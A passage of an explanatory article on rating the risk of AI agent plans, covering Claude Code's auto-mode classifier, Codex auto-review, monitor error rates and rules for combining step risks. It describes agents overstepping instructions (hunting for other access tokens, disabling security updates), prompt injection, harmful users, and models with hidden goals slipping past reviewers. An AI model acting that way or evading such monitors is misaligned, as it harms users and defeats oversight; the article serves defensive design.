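# Classifying the risk of multi-step AI agent plans and detecting harmful tasks split into harmless-looking steps

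## Agent plans and what it means to rate their risk

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with access to tools, such as a command line, a database or an email account. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent can also delete files, move money and send messages, and some of those effects are permanent. Rating the risk of an agent's plan means assigning its planned actions, one by one or as a whole, to an ordered category such as low, medium, high or critical. This category, or risk tier, determines whether the actions run unattended, wait for a person or never run. Rating plans is difficult partly because a user can split a harmful task into requests that each look ordinary, so that no single action reveals the aim.

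The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), finds no consensus on the definition of "agent", but it identifies common features, namely some independence in planning, deciding and acting over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic gave a much shorter definition, "models using tools in a loop", at a workshop where the programmer Willison (2025) heard her speak. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, and the difference matters for risk. In a workflow, program code fixes the order of the model's calls in advance, whereas in an agent the model directs the process as it goes. A reviewer can therefore learn every path a workflow may take by reading its code, but cannot do the same for an agent, because its path is decided only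 as it runs.

### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent software assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final reply to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final reply. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls between a user's message and that reply.

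The model only outputs text that names a tool and its arguments. Ordinary software carries out the call, so a separate check can inspect the request and stop it before it runs.

Take an office agent that can reach a company's customer database, its file store and its mail. An employee asks it to send a partner firm the quarterly report. The agent

1. reads the customer table,
2. computes totals,
3. writes the report,
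4. deletes a temporary copy,
5. emails the report outside the company.

Each of these is a step, meaning one action, usually one tool call with its arguments. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, write the action at step t as a pair, a_t = (u_t, x_t), where u_t is the tool and x_t its arguments. The tool's name alone gives little basis for rating the risk. Step 4 is a delete call, and only its argument shows whether it deletes a scratch file or the company's ledger.

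The five steps, listed before any of them has run, are a plan. A trajectory is the record of what then happens. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) defines it as the sequence of actions and the observations they return,

τ_t = ((a_1, o_1), …, (a_t, o_t)),

and models the agent as a policy π that draws the next action from the task x and the trajectory so far: a_{t+1} ~ π(· | x, τ_t). The office agent settles on its actual step 2, in other words, only after it has seen what the customer table contains. If the table is missing a month, the agent may go looking for the figures elsewhere, and step 2 becomes several steps that the plan never listed. A plan is therefore a forecast, and Codex even includes a tool with which the model revises its plan in mid-task. (Sun and colleagues use "plan" more narrowly, for the short text in which an agent states its next action just before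 taking it.)

A safeguard can rate the whole plan before anything runs, each step just before it runs, or the trajectory once it is complete. *StepGuard* (2026) trains one guard model, which labels text or actions as safe or unsafe, to do the last two. Before each step, the model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions, the history and the proposed action. After the run, it receives the complete trajectory. The later rating uses more evidence but comes too late to prevent harm. For example, nobody can recall data that has already left the system, as Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026).

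### What a rating is for

A risk rating has no effect until someone attaches a response to it. *AgentTrust* (2026), a system that intercepts tool calls, separates its five ordered risk levels (none, low, medium, high, critical) from its four verdicts (allow, warn, block, review). Allow and warn let the action run. Review escalates the action, which means handing it to a person or a second policy. *DreamGuard* (2026) has three verdicts, pass, hold and block, and uses hold when the evidence is weak or risk has built up over earlier steps. The IMDA framework recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, because continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale.

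Another response is to send the plan back for revision. Sun and colleagues added this option after testing existing guardrails on legitimate tasks in which an attacker had planted an instruction. The guardrails detected 58.57% of the attacks on average. Among the detected cases, they stopped fewer than 37.26%, and the agent completed the user's legitimate task in under 2.31%. A verdict of "unsafe" gave the agent no guidance on how to continue. Their guard model, Tri-Guard, chooses among proceed, update and refuse, and with an update it returns written feedback that the agent uses to draft a new action. Across four agents on AgentSecurityBench, with instructions planted either in the user's request or in tool results, attacks succeeded 10.42% of the time with this system and 74.45% without any guardrail, while task completion rose from 28.45% to 68.60%. A more informative comparison is with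 ToolSafe, a stricter guardrail. With the open model Qwen3-32B as the agent and instructions planted in tool results, attacks succeeded 10.15% of the time under ToolSafe and 6.05% under Tri-Guard, while task completion was 15.96% and 61.59% respectively. These are benchmark attacks, and Tri-Guard was trained on examples of the same general kinds.

In OpenAI's Codex, a second agent can stand in for the user whenever the first agent asks to act outside its sandbox, a closed-off area with limited file and network access. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The second agent reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and denying seven. After four of the denials, the first agent found a safer way to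 continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. These proportions depend heavily on the sandbox's limits, since a tighter sandbox would send far more actions to review.

### What goes into a rating

Severity is how much harm an action does if it does harm. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, divides it into intensity (whether a transfer is $500 or $500,000) and scale (whether the same leaked passwords reach one person or a thousand). Likelihood is the probability that the harm occurs, and a very severe harm can be unlikely. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) separates the two in a system that decides when a small model should hand a step to a larger one. A classifier estimates the probability that the small model's proposed action is wrong, and the system requires more confidence for a destructive action than for a search. In the office example, the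 most likely failure is perhaps an error in the totals, which a colleague can correct in a minute, while a wrong recipient is less likely but much worse.

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state. By the test in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), a draft that the user can discard is reversible and a deletion from a store without version history is not. *AURA-Eval* treats restoring the data as a technical question and undoing the consequences as a separate, practical one. An administrator might be able to remove the report from the partner's inbox, but the partner may already have read it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) organises its twelve classes of action by reversibility. On that scale, a fully autonomous read-only agent ranks as less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. The ranking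 excludes data leaks through security holes, and it does not apply to the office agent, which reads customer data in step 1 and sends a document out in step 5.

An action is authorised if someone entitled to decide has permitted that particular action. This differs from technical permission, since the office agent's account may be able to delete thousands of files that nobody asked it to touch. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the classifier that approves or blocks actions in the company's coding agent, treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to clean up some branches of a code repository therefore does not cover deleting them in bulk. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for checking agents' actions as they run, denies the deletion of database records by default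 but can allow it where the deletion clearly fits what the user wants. It can also deny an action that the written policy permits if the action does not fit the rest of the session. The employee in the example asked for the report to go to the partner, which authorises step 5 for that report and that recipient, but nobody authorised deleting anything.

### Two kinds of error

A monitor is a second system that reads an agent's trajectory and flags or blocks what it classifies as harmful. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through. Many papers instead report recall, which is one minus the false negative rate.

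Lowering the false positive rate tends to raise the false negative rate, as Anthropic's classifier shows. Its first stage is a fast filter instructed to err towards blocking, and its second is a slower model that reasons about whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, adding the second stage cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, or from 850 interruptions to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions. But on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, it raised the false negative rate from 6.6% to 17%, or about nine of the 52. The true rate is quite uncertain because the sample is so small. Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the classifier recognised the danger but accepted as consent something the user had said that did not cover the action.

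Harmless actions vastly outnumber harmful ones in ordinary use, so the false positive rate largely determines how much work a monitor creates. Pramod and colleagues therefore require monitors to flag fewer than 10% of harmless trajectories, and compare their recall within that limit.

### Where the danger comes from

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it oversteps its instructions, makes an honest mistake, follows a planted instruction, or pursues a goal of its own. The list leaves out the user, who may also have harmful goals and whose messages the classifier treats as evidence of what is allowed. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in four other countries, describes a scenario in which a malicious insider asks a software update agent to apply a security patch to every machine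 and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do both, so it installs the patch and removes evidence from the logs.

An agent that oversteps pursues the user's goal by means the user would not have approved. In an example from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit an authentication error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens. The directorate's guide describes an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates because they require a restart.

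An agent makes an honest mistake when it is wrong about what an action affects. It may confuse a shared resource with a test copy, or someone else's branch with its own. When one user told an agent to cancel "my job", the agent picked the job with the most similar name on the computing cluster and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to a colleague.

In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in material the agent reads, such as a web page, file or incoming email, and the agent follows it as if the user had given it. Sun and colleagues separate this case from that of a harmful user because the agent should refuse a harmful request, but should still finish a legitimate task after reading a poisoned web page. *StepGuard* similarly distinguishes the presence of a risk source from an unsafe verdict, because an agent that reads a planted instruction and ignores it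 has done nothing wrong.

The remaining source is a model that pursues a goal of its own. In the version of its post online in June 2026, Anthropic reported that it did not see this in practice, although it evaluates every model for such behavior before release. The directorate's guide is less certain, noting that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception. Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on their reviewer here because a model that hides its intent could write a benign-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check.

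Anthropic blocks the action in all four of its cases. The cause may not matter for a single action, but it matters a good deal for escalation. Asking the user will usually clear up an overstep or a mistake and often exposes an injected instruction, but it doesn't help if the user has the harmful goal. It may also fail if the user has only the agent's own account of what the action does, which is one reason Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from its classifier's input.

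Any of the five could explain the office agent's email. The employee might be about to join the partner firm and want the customer list inside the report. The agent might attach the full table because the partner could find it useful, or confuse two firms with similar names and pick the wrong one. A note in a customer record might contain an instruction to copy in another address. A model with an aim of its own might use step 4 to delete a file that showed what it had done. In each case, a log of only the tool names would show the same five steps.

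The example raises three questions. The first is how risky each step is, including whether deleting a file of unknown importance is riskier than reading a customer table. The second is how risky the whole plan is, given that reading the table matters mainly because an email is sent outside the company four steps later. The third is how anyone would know if the five steps served a hidden goal.

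## How a single step is rated

Anthropic and OpenAI have published the procedures that decide whether their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, may run an action. Each procedure sorts actions by what they can affect, allows most of them on that basis alone, and has a model judge the rest. Neither procedure outputs a probability of harm.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

In auto mode, Claude Code works without asking the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the product's current documentation, sets out a fixed order of checks, and the first one that applies settles the matter:

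1. The user's own rules can allow a particular tool or command, forbid it, or require a prompt.
2. Read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder run without review.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and calls to outside services.

Edits in the project folder don't go through the classifier because the user can review them afterwards in version control. Writes to a few protected locations, such as the agent's own configuration, go to the classifier even when a user's rule allows them. Claude Code also suspends any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command. Anthropic points out that these rules would let the commands that could do the most damage bypass the classifier.

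The classifier checks an action against a list of block rules, then against exceptions, and then against what the user authorised. Anthropic sorts its default block rules, of which there are more than twenty, into four groups:

- destroying or leaking data, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk
- weakening security, such as turning off logging
- crossing a trust boundary, such as running code copied from an outside repository
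- bypassing review or affecting other people, such as deploying to a production system

The list changes often. The original post on auto mode listed pushing directly to a project's main branch as an example from the last group, but according to the current documentation, such pushes are allowed and the classifier checks their content. Newer rules block the agent from merging a change that no human has approved or disabling a test that guards access control. The exceptions are narrower, such as installing packages that the project already declares and deleting jobs that the agent started earlier in the session.

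Anthropic divides block rules into soft denials, which the user can override, and hard denials, which apply whatever the user asks. An exception lifts a soft denial, and so does a message in which the user directly describes the exact action. For a force push, which overwrites the shared history of a project, "force-push this branch" is direct enough. The only built-in hard denial covers sending sensitive data outside. A user who still wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

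Users can also forbid actions in conversation. If a user tells the agent not to push until they have reviewed the work, the classifier blocks pushes it would otherwise allow, even if the agent concludes that the condition has been met. The classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation at every check, but Claude Code shortens long conversations and may remove the message that contained it. Anthropic therefore recommends a written deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

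For each decision, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except read-only lookups. It does not receive the results of those calls, so instructions planted on a web page cannot reach it directly, but it also misses facts that appear only in the results. For example, the agent may issue a command to delete a folder and everything in it, identifying the folder by a variable whose value came from earlier output. The classifier cannot tell which folder this is, so it blocks the command until the agent writes out the actual path or the user names the folder.

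### Auto-review in Codex

In Codex, the sandbox makes the first cut. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the requests that trigger a review:

- a command that needs more permissions than the sandbox grants
- a network request that the sandbox blocks
- a file edit outside the permitted folders
- a call to an outside tool that requires approval
- a visit to a new website in the agent's browser

Codex and Claude Code treat some deletions differently. Codex can delete a file in the project folder without review because the sandbox lets it write there. Claude Code sends the shell command for the same deletion to its classifier, whose default rules block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. OpenAI relies more on recovery here and advises users to save versions of their work often so they can roll back.

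For outside tools, Codex uses the tools' own labels. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a tool labeled destructive always needs approval, even if it is also labeled read-only. This is the safer choice when labels conflict, but it offers little protection if a developer omitted the destructive label.

A second agent then reviews the request. Trębacz and colleagues keep the two roles separate because the main agent is trained to finish the user's task, which pushes it to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. The reviewer receives the exact request and a condensed transcript containing the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their outputs. It does not receive the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does.

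OpenAI gives its reviewer the agent's own messages and the tool outputs, both of which Anthropic removes. A reviewer can use the outputs to check where a file path or an email address came from, but it also reads anything an attacker has planted in them. When Anthropic tried including both, its classifier did worse on real cases of agents overstepping their instructions. That result may not carry over to OpenAI's reviewer, which is a different model with a different prompt and can investigate for itself.

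The reviewer assigns each action one of four risk levels. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can run when the policy allows them. A high-risk action needs sufficient authorisation from the user and must not match a deny rule. The policy denies critical-risk actions outright. If the reviewer fails, times out or returns unreadable output, the action does not run.

The reviewer grades the user's authorisation separately from the action's risk. A third-party guide, *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026), lists four authorisation grades (unknown, low, medium and high), which the reviewer reports with the risk level and a written rationale. Two equally high-risk requests can therefore get opposite verdicts because one user asked for the action and the other did not. OpenAI (2026) describes its internal use of Codex in the same terms, with automatic approval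 for low-risk actions and for high-risk actions that the user has sufficiently authorised.

An early version of the reviewer, introduced in the code change *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, gave each request a single risk score and approved the request automatically only if the score was below 80. Someone deciding whether to overrule the reviewer would want to know whether the possible damage was large or the user had never asked for the action, but a score of 85 alone does not show which.

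Codex lets users override a denial, but only for one retry of the exact action. The reviewer then assesses the retry, taking the override into account, and can still deny it if the policy doesn't allow users to authorize that kind of action.

### Why the same command gets different ratings

A push uploads saved changes to a remote copy of a repository, which holds a project's files and their history. Pushing a company's source code to the team's private repository is routine, but pushing it to a public one publishes the code. The two commands can be identical except for the destination, and sometimes the destination is a setting that does not appear in the command.

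Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes rules that consider both the content and its destination. Confidential material may go to a private repository but not to a public one where it does not belong. The rules are stricter for secrets such as passwords and for other people's personal data, and a private destination never makes sending either acceptable.

These rules depend on whether a repository is public. The classifier treats a repository as private unless its name and host, or evidence in the parts of the conversation it can read, indicate otherwise. It does not receive tool results, so it misses the answer if the agent looks up the repository's visibility. It does receive user messages, so users who work with public repositories have good reason to say so at the start. Otherwise, the classifier may rate a push on the assumption that the repository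 is private.

The risk of a step also depends on the state of the files. One common command discards all changes that the user has not yet saved to the repository's history, which can be a day's work or nothing at all. Claude Code therefore checks for unsaved changes before such a command runs and gives the result to the classifier. This is a deliberate exception to the rule of withholding tool results from the classifier. It is safe in that Claude Code runs the check itself instead of relying on the agent's report.

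### Where one step ends and the next begins

A tool call is a convenient unit to rate, but one call can contain several commands, and a harmless-looking call can start a program that does a great deal. Anthropic instructs its classifier to rate the real effect of an action and to treat commands joined into one line as a single action. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the classifier rates the run by what the program contains. If a script assembles a command from pieces, the classifier rates the assembled command.

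Without these rules, the order of checks would leave a gap. Writing a script in the project folder passes without review as an ordinary edit, and the later command to run it may contain little more than a file name. The classifier can connect the two because the agent's earlier tool call contains the script's text. If the agent only downloaded the script, its text never appears in a tool call, and the classifier cannot make this connection. The default rules therefore separately block the agent from downloading code and executing it.

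Some effects come much later than the action. Many projects have an automated pipeline that tests and publishes the code after each change, and the pipeline's instructions are files in the repository. An edit to those files could make the pipeline send out a password the next time it runs. Anthropic has the classifier block such a change when the agent commits or pushes it, even if that doesn't start the pipeline. To lift the block, the user has to name what the change will do when it runs, not just give permission to push. Similarly, when an agent delegates work to a second agent, Claude Code rates the task description before the second agent starts.

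Fixed rules cannot account for effects in this way. Codex lets users exempt commands from review by their opening words, and OpenAI's own configuration exempts some, such as commands that only display proposed code changes. This works when the opening words determine what the command can do, but a command beginning with "python" can run a program that does anything the user's account can do. OpenAI warns that such broad exemptions often remove the boundary that Auto-review guards, and Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of the company's own users had exempted every command beginning with "python".

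### A scale for severity

Verdicts such as "allow" and "block" don't measure how bad an action would have been. Anthropic needed such a measure to compare auto mode with manual approval in real use. From May to June 2026, it took sessions flagged by its safety systems and had a model grade each one on two scales from 0 to 10. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data.

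The first scale measures the severity of the harm. Anthropic gives three reference points:

- 0 is a fully reversible action confined to the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file.
- 7 is harm to a production system, such as deleting rows from its database.
- 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

The second scale measures how explicitly the user asked for the action. With both grades, Anthropic could count serious harm that nobody requested separately from harm that a user ordered. The two grades resemble those in Auto-review, but Anthropic applied them after the fact and does not describe them as part of the live classifier.

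The severity scale combines how far the harm reaches and whether anyone can undo it. Harm that reaches further is usually harder to undo, but not always. Deleting the only copy of someone's private notes is irreversible but affects one person, while a brief outage can affect a whole company and leave no lasting damage. The published reference points are not enough to determine a grade for either case. They also only rank harms in order. A 10 is worse than a 5 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying a grade by a probability would not give a meaningful expected harm.

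### Separating probability from cost

That multiplication needs costs on a scale where twice the number means twice the loss. Given such costs, the decision follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, C_FA the cost of accepting a harmful action, and C_FR the cost of rejecting a harmless one. Accepting has an expected cost of p × C_FA, and rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FR. Rejection is the cheaper choice when

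p ≥ C_FR / (C_FA + C_FR).

If accepting a harmful action is as bad as rejecting a harmless one, the threshold for rejecting an action is a 0.5 probability of harm. If accepting a harmful action is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 0.091. An action with a 20% chance of harm should therefore run in the first case but not in the second. The 20% estimate should stay the same in both cases because the action is the same.

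Language models do not reliably keep the two apart. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, tested four models as reviewers of code patches, which are proposed changes to a program. They used 720 patches, one that passed an automated test and one that failed it for each of 360 known problems. The models estimated the probability that each patch would fail and decided whether to accept it. Matched prompts differed only in the lines that gave the costs and the resulting threshold.

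Moving from equal costs to ten-to-one costs shifted the reported probability by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, depending on the model. After subtracting the variation that appears when a model receives the same prompt twice, the researchers were left with a shift of 2.0 to 6.8 points, and they could not rule out zero for the model with the smallest shift. Three of the four models reported lower probabilities of failure on average when failure cost more, the opposite of what caution would produce. One model gave the threshold as its estimate in 37 of the 80 cases where the prompt stated it, and in none of the 80 matched cases where the prompt did not.

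The shift made decisions worse. When accepting a bad patch was penalized ten times as heavily as rejecting a good one, a reviewer that rejected everything would lose 1 point per problem, because it would turn down one good patch. The four models' own decisions lost between 1.37 and 3.74 points. Kudum and colleagues then used code to apply the same strict threshold to the probabilities the models had given under equal penalties. Losses fell to between 1.00 and 1.13 points, mainly because the code rejected nearly every patch. In another design, the reviewer was not told the penalties, and code combined its estimate with a second model's score before applying the threshold. This design accepted 58% to 68% of patches under equal penalties and none at ten to one. Keeping the penalties out of the estimate removed one source of error, but the estimates were still too inaccurate to justify approving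 any patches at ten to one.

The figures come from code patches, half of them faulty by design, so they do not transfer to agents, whose actions are rarely harmful. The method applies more widely, though. Anyone who runs a reviewer can keep an action the same, change the policy text, and check whether the risk rating changes. Auto-review would suit this test well because one model reads the policy and produces both the risk level and the verdict.

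### Rating the office agent

Each of the office agent's five steps can now be assigned a probability of harm. Harm here means damage that a colleague could not fix in a few minutes, so an ordinary error in the totals does not count. The probabilities are assumed for illustration, not measured.

| Step | Probability of harm | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the customer table | 0.01 | Reading changes nothing, and the agent's account has access. The agent may still load personal records that it does not need. |
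| 2. Compute totals | 0 | The calculation affects nothing outside the task, and a colleague can correct a mistake. |
| 3. Write the report | 0.01 | The agent creates a new file. There is a small chance that it overwrites an existing one. |
| 4. Delete a temporary copy | 0.03 | The agent made the copy itself and gives its exact path. It may still pick the wrong file. |
| 5. Email the report outside the company | 0.05 | The employee named the report and the recipient. The agent may use a wrong address or include customer details. |

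A company with good logs could replace these guesses with frequencies. A value of 0.03 for step 4 would then mean that about three in 100 such deletions removed a file someone needed. Each value depends on the circumstances in the right-hand column. For step 4, 0.03 would be too low if the agent deleted every file matching a pattern instead of one named file. Claude Code's default rules block deletions by pattern in shared temporary folders. For step 5, 0.05 would be too low if the employee had written only "send it to the partner" and the agent had looked up the address.

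New evidence should change the probability itself. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of harmful emails and 20% of harmless ones, and it flags this email. The flag multiplies the odds of harm by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19, and the probability rises from 0.05 to about 0.17. Kudum and colleagues found that, in 11 of 12 comparisons, doing this arithmetic in code gave more accurate probabilities than asking the reviewer to revise its own estimate.

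The severity of a mistake enters the calculation only at the end, where it sets the probability threshold above which the agent should ask the employee. If sending customer details to a stranger is 100 times as bad as asking an unnecessary question, the threshold is 1/101, or about 0.01, and the agent should ask before sending the email even without a warning from the monitor. If the file store keeps earlier versions, a mistaken deletion might be only ten times as bad as an unnecessary question. The threshold is then about 0.091, so the deletion, which has a 0.03 probability of being a mistake, can run unattended. If the store keeps no earlier versions and the wrong file might be the company's ledger, the ratio could easily reach 100 again, and the agent should stop and ask at the same probability.

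## Is a plan as risky as its most dangerous step?

The office agent's five steps have probabilities of harm of 0.01, 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. The most-dangerous-step rule gives a plan the highest rating among its steps, so this plan gets 0.05, the same as the email. If the step ratings are right, the plan's risk is at least 0.05. If the steps fail independently, the chance that at least one does harm is almost twice that.

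A system can judge a plan by its most dangerous step without anyone having chosen that rule. Claude Code and Codex check actions one at a time, so a whole task runs unattended as long as no single action crosses the limit, however many come close. The rating of an action can take earlier steps into account, but it still covers only that action.

### Six ways to combine step ratings

Let p_1, …, p_n be the probabilities that each of n steps causes harm. The main candidates for the plan's rating are:

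- the maximum, which is the largest p_j
- noisy-OR, 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n), the probability that at least one step causes harm if the steps are independent
- the sum, p_1 + … + p_n
- the mean, which is the sum divided by n
- a high percentile, such as the 95th, which is the smallest rating that at least 95% of the steps do not exceed
- a tail average, which is the mean of the riskiest few steps

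For the office plan, noisy-OR is 1 − (0.99 × 1 × 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 0.097. The table compares this plan with a ten-step plan in which each step has a 0.05 probability of harm.

| Rule | Office plan | Ten steps at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Average of the two riskiest steps | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 95th percentile | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Maximum | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.097 | 0.40 |
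| Sum | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The choice of rule can change the decision. If accepting a harmful plan is ten times as bad as stopping a harmless one, the risk threshold for stopping a plan is about 0.091. The office plan's risk score is above this threshold under noisy-OR and the sum, but below it under the other four rules.

### Why the maximum is a lower bound

The maximum is never larger than noisy-OR, and noisy-OR is never larger than the sum. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026), which presents a method for deciding when to accept an agent's run, includes a short proof of this.

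The lower bound follows from the riskiest step, k. The noisy-OR product contains the factor 1 − p_k, and every other factor is at most 1, so the product is at most 1 − p_k. One minus the product is therefore at least p_k.

For the upper bound, add the steps one at a time. If noisy-OR has reached R, a further step with probability p changes it to

1 − (1 − R)(1 − p) = R + p − Rp ≤ R + p.

Each step raises noisy-OR by at most its own probability, so the total cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities. The two differ by the overlap terms Rp, which are tiny when the probabilities are small. The office plan therefore gets 0.097 from noisy-OR and 0.10 from the sum.

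The true probability of at least one harm also lies between the maximum and the sum, however the steps depend on each other. Suppose the ten steps, each with a 0.05 probability of harm, are ten emails. If they all go to one address and the only danger is that the address is wrong, either all ten reach the wrong place or none do, so the probability of at least one harm is 0.05. If at most one of the emails can go wrong, the probability is 0.50.

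If the maximum is above the threshold, the plan should stop, and if the sum is below the threshold, the plan can run. Only plans in between require an assumption about independence. The office plan is one of them, since 0.091 lies between 0.05 and 0.10. All of this depends on the step ratings covering the harm, including harm that arises only from how steps connect, such as customer data read in step 1 leaving the company in step 5.

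### The case for the maximum

Many systems rank actions by risk without giving them probabilities. Codex's four risk levels and Anthropic's severity grades both work this way. A ranking is enough to rate a plan by its highest-risk step, but not to tell whether two medium steps add up to a high one. To use noisy-OR, someone would first have to assign a probability to each level, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Ten medium steps give a plan a rating of 0.18 if medium means 0.02, and 0.65 if it means 0.10.

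The maximum is also easy to audit, because a person who disagrees with the rating can examine and dispute the one step that produced it. When a noisy-OR combines ten steps at 0.05 into a rating of 0.40, there is no obvious step to examine first.

Sometimes one step is reason enough to stop a plan. If a plan includes deleting the only copy of the company's ledger, a reviewer should stop it, however the other steps are rated.

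Government secrecy rules offer a precedent. Each portion of a classified US document, such as a paragraph, has its own marking. Under a federal regulation in the eCFR, the highest-marked portion determines the classification of the whole, so one secret paragraph makes a hundred-page document secret. But the National Archives' *Marking Classified National Security Information* (2010), a handbook for applying the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), also has a heading for "classification by compilation", which means classifying a collection of items that are harmless one by one but reveal something sensitive together. People who mark documents therefore have to consider what the portions reveal together as well as the highest individual marking.

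The precedent of document classification supports using the maximum to measure severity more than probability. A classification level ranks the damage that disclosure would do, and a leaked document usually leaks all at once, so a document with ten secret paragraphs is still classified only as secret. But each step of a plan is a separate opportunity for harm, so the maximum can reasonably describe the plan's worst single outcome and still understate the chance that something goes wrong.

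### Accumulation and safeguards

Suppose an agent deletes 200 files one at a time, and each deletion has a 0.001 probability of removing a file that someone needs. The maximum step risk is 0.001, while noisy-OR gives 1 − 0.999^200, or about 0.18. If the agent deleted the same files with a single command, a careful reviewer would rate that one step at about 0.18. The maximum therefore depends on how the agent divides the same work into steps.

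The maximum also doesn't fall when another step in the plan is a safeguard. For example, a plan might have one step, a deletion with a 0.20 probability of destroying something valuable. If the agent first makes a backup and tests that it can restore the files, and this added step has a 0.01 probability of doing harm, the maximum is still 0.20. Noisy-OR rises slightly, to 0.208, even though the plan is now safer. The mean falls to 0.105, but adding any other step rated 0.01, such as listing a folder, would lower it just as much.

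No rule that combines fixed ratings can solve this, so the deletion's rating has to account for the backup. If restoring the files works 95% of the time, the chance that the deletion causes a lasting loss is 0.20 × 0.05, or 0.01. With that rating, the maximum rule gives the plan a risk of 0.01 and noisy-OR gives about 0.02. The order of the steps also matters, because a backup made after the deletion is useless, but all six rules give the same result for any order.

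A reviewer can give this credit only if it can confirm that the backup worked. Claude Code's classifier does not receive command output, so it has little basis for telling a tested backup from a failed one. Codex's reviewer does receive command output, so it is better able to tell them apart.

### Problems with the alternatives

Noisy-OR assumes that steps fail independently, but steps in the same task often share a cause of failure. If an agent sends ten emails to one address that has a 0.05 probability of being wrong, noisy-OR gives a 0.40 probability of harm when the true probability is 0.05. The formula is exact without the independence assumption if each p_j is the probability that step j causes harm given that no earlier step has, because it then multiplies the chances of getting safely past each step in turn. In the example, the first email has a probability of 0.05. If it reached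 the right person, the other nine will too, so their probabilities are zero and the result is 0.05. These conditional probabilities are harder to estimate, and a reviewer that rates each step in isolation doesn't produce them.

The noisy-OR score also rises with plan length, which is correct if the small step probabilities are accurate. Ten steps at 0.01 give 0.096, just above the 0.091 threshold. A model that never rates a step below 0.01, even when the agent only lists a folder, would therefore stop every plan of ten or more steps, even harmless ones. Errors that hardly matter for a single step, such as giving 0.01 instead of 0.0001, can determine the rating of a long plan.

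The sum has the same problem, and it is not a probability once it passes 1, which takes only 21 steps at 0.05. Adding is correct for expected losses, though, whether or not the steps are independent, provided that the losses themselves add. If a mistaken deletion is again as bad as ten unnecessary questions and an email to a stranger is as bad as 100, the expected loss from steps 4 and 5 is 0.03 × 10 + 0.05 × 100, or 5.3 questions. The email accounts for 5.0 of this, so counting only the worst step misses little here. With ten such emails, it would miss most of the expected loss.

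The mean dilutes the risk of a single dangerous step. A plan with one step at 0.90 and 29 at zero has a mean of 0.03, and an agent could lower that further by reading more files. A high percentile has a similar weakness in long plans. In a plan of 100 steps, the 95th percentile leaves out the five riskiest, so one disastrous step has no effect on it. In a plan of fewer than 20 steps, that percentile is the maximum. A tail average always includes the worst step but may understate its risk. In the 30-step plan, the average of the two riskiest steps is 0.45.

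### Setting the cutoff from past runs

Few experiments are relevant to the choice between these rules, and the closest ones don't measure harm. Opoku and Banahene measure failed retrievals, tool calls and answers. *TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses signs of uncertainty to predict whether an agent will fail its task. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) detects departures from the task the user authorised.

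Opoku and Banahene combine step scores by noisy-OR but do not treat the result as a probability. They use it to rank runs and then set the cutoff from data, a technique called conformal risk control. The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect n completed runs.
2. Give each step a risk score that the system could have computed while the agent was running, such as one minus the confidence of a document search.
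3. Give each step an audited label that records whether it actually failed. The label can come from a person, a known correct answer or an automatic check.
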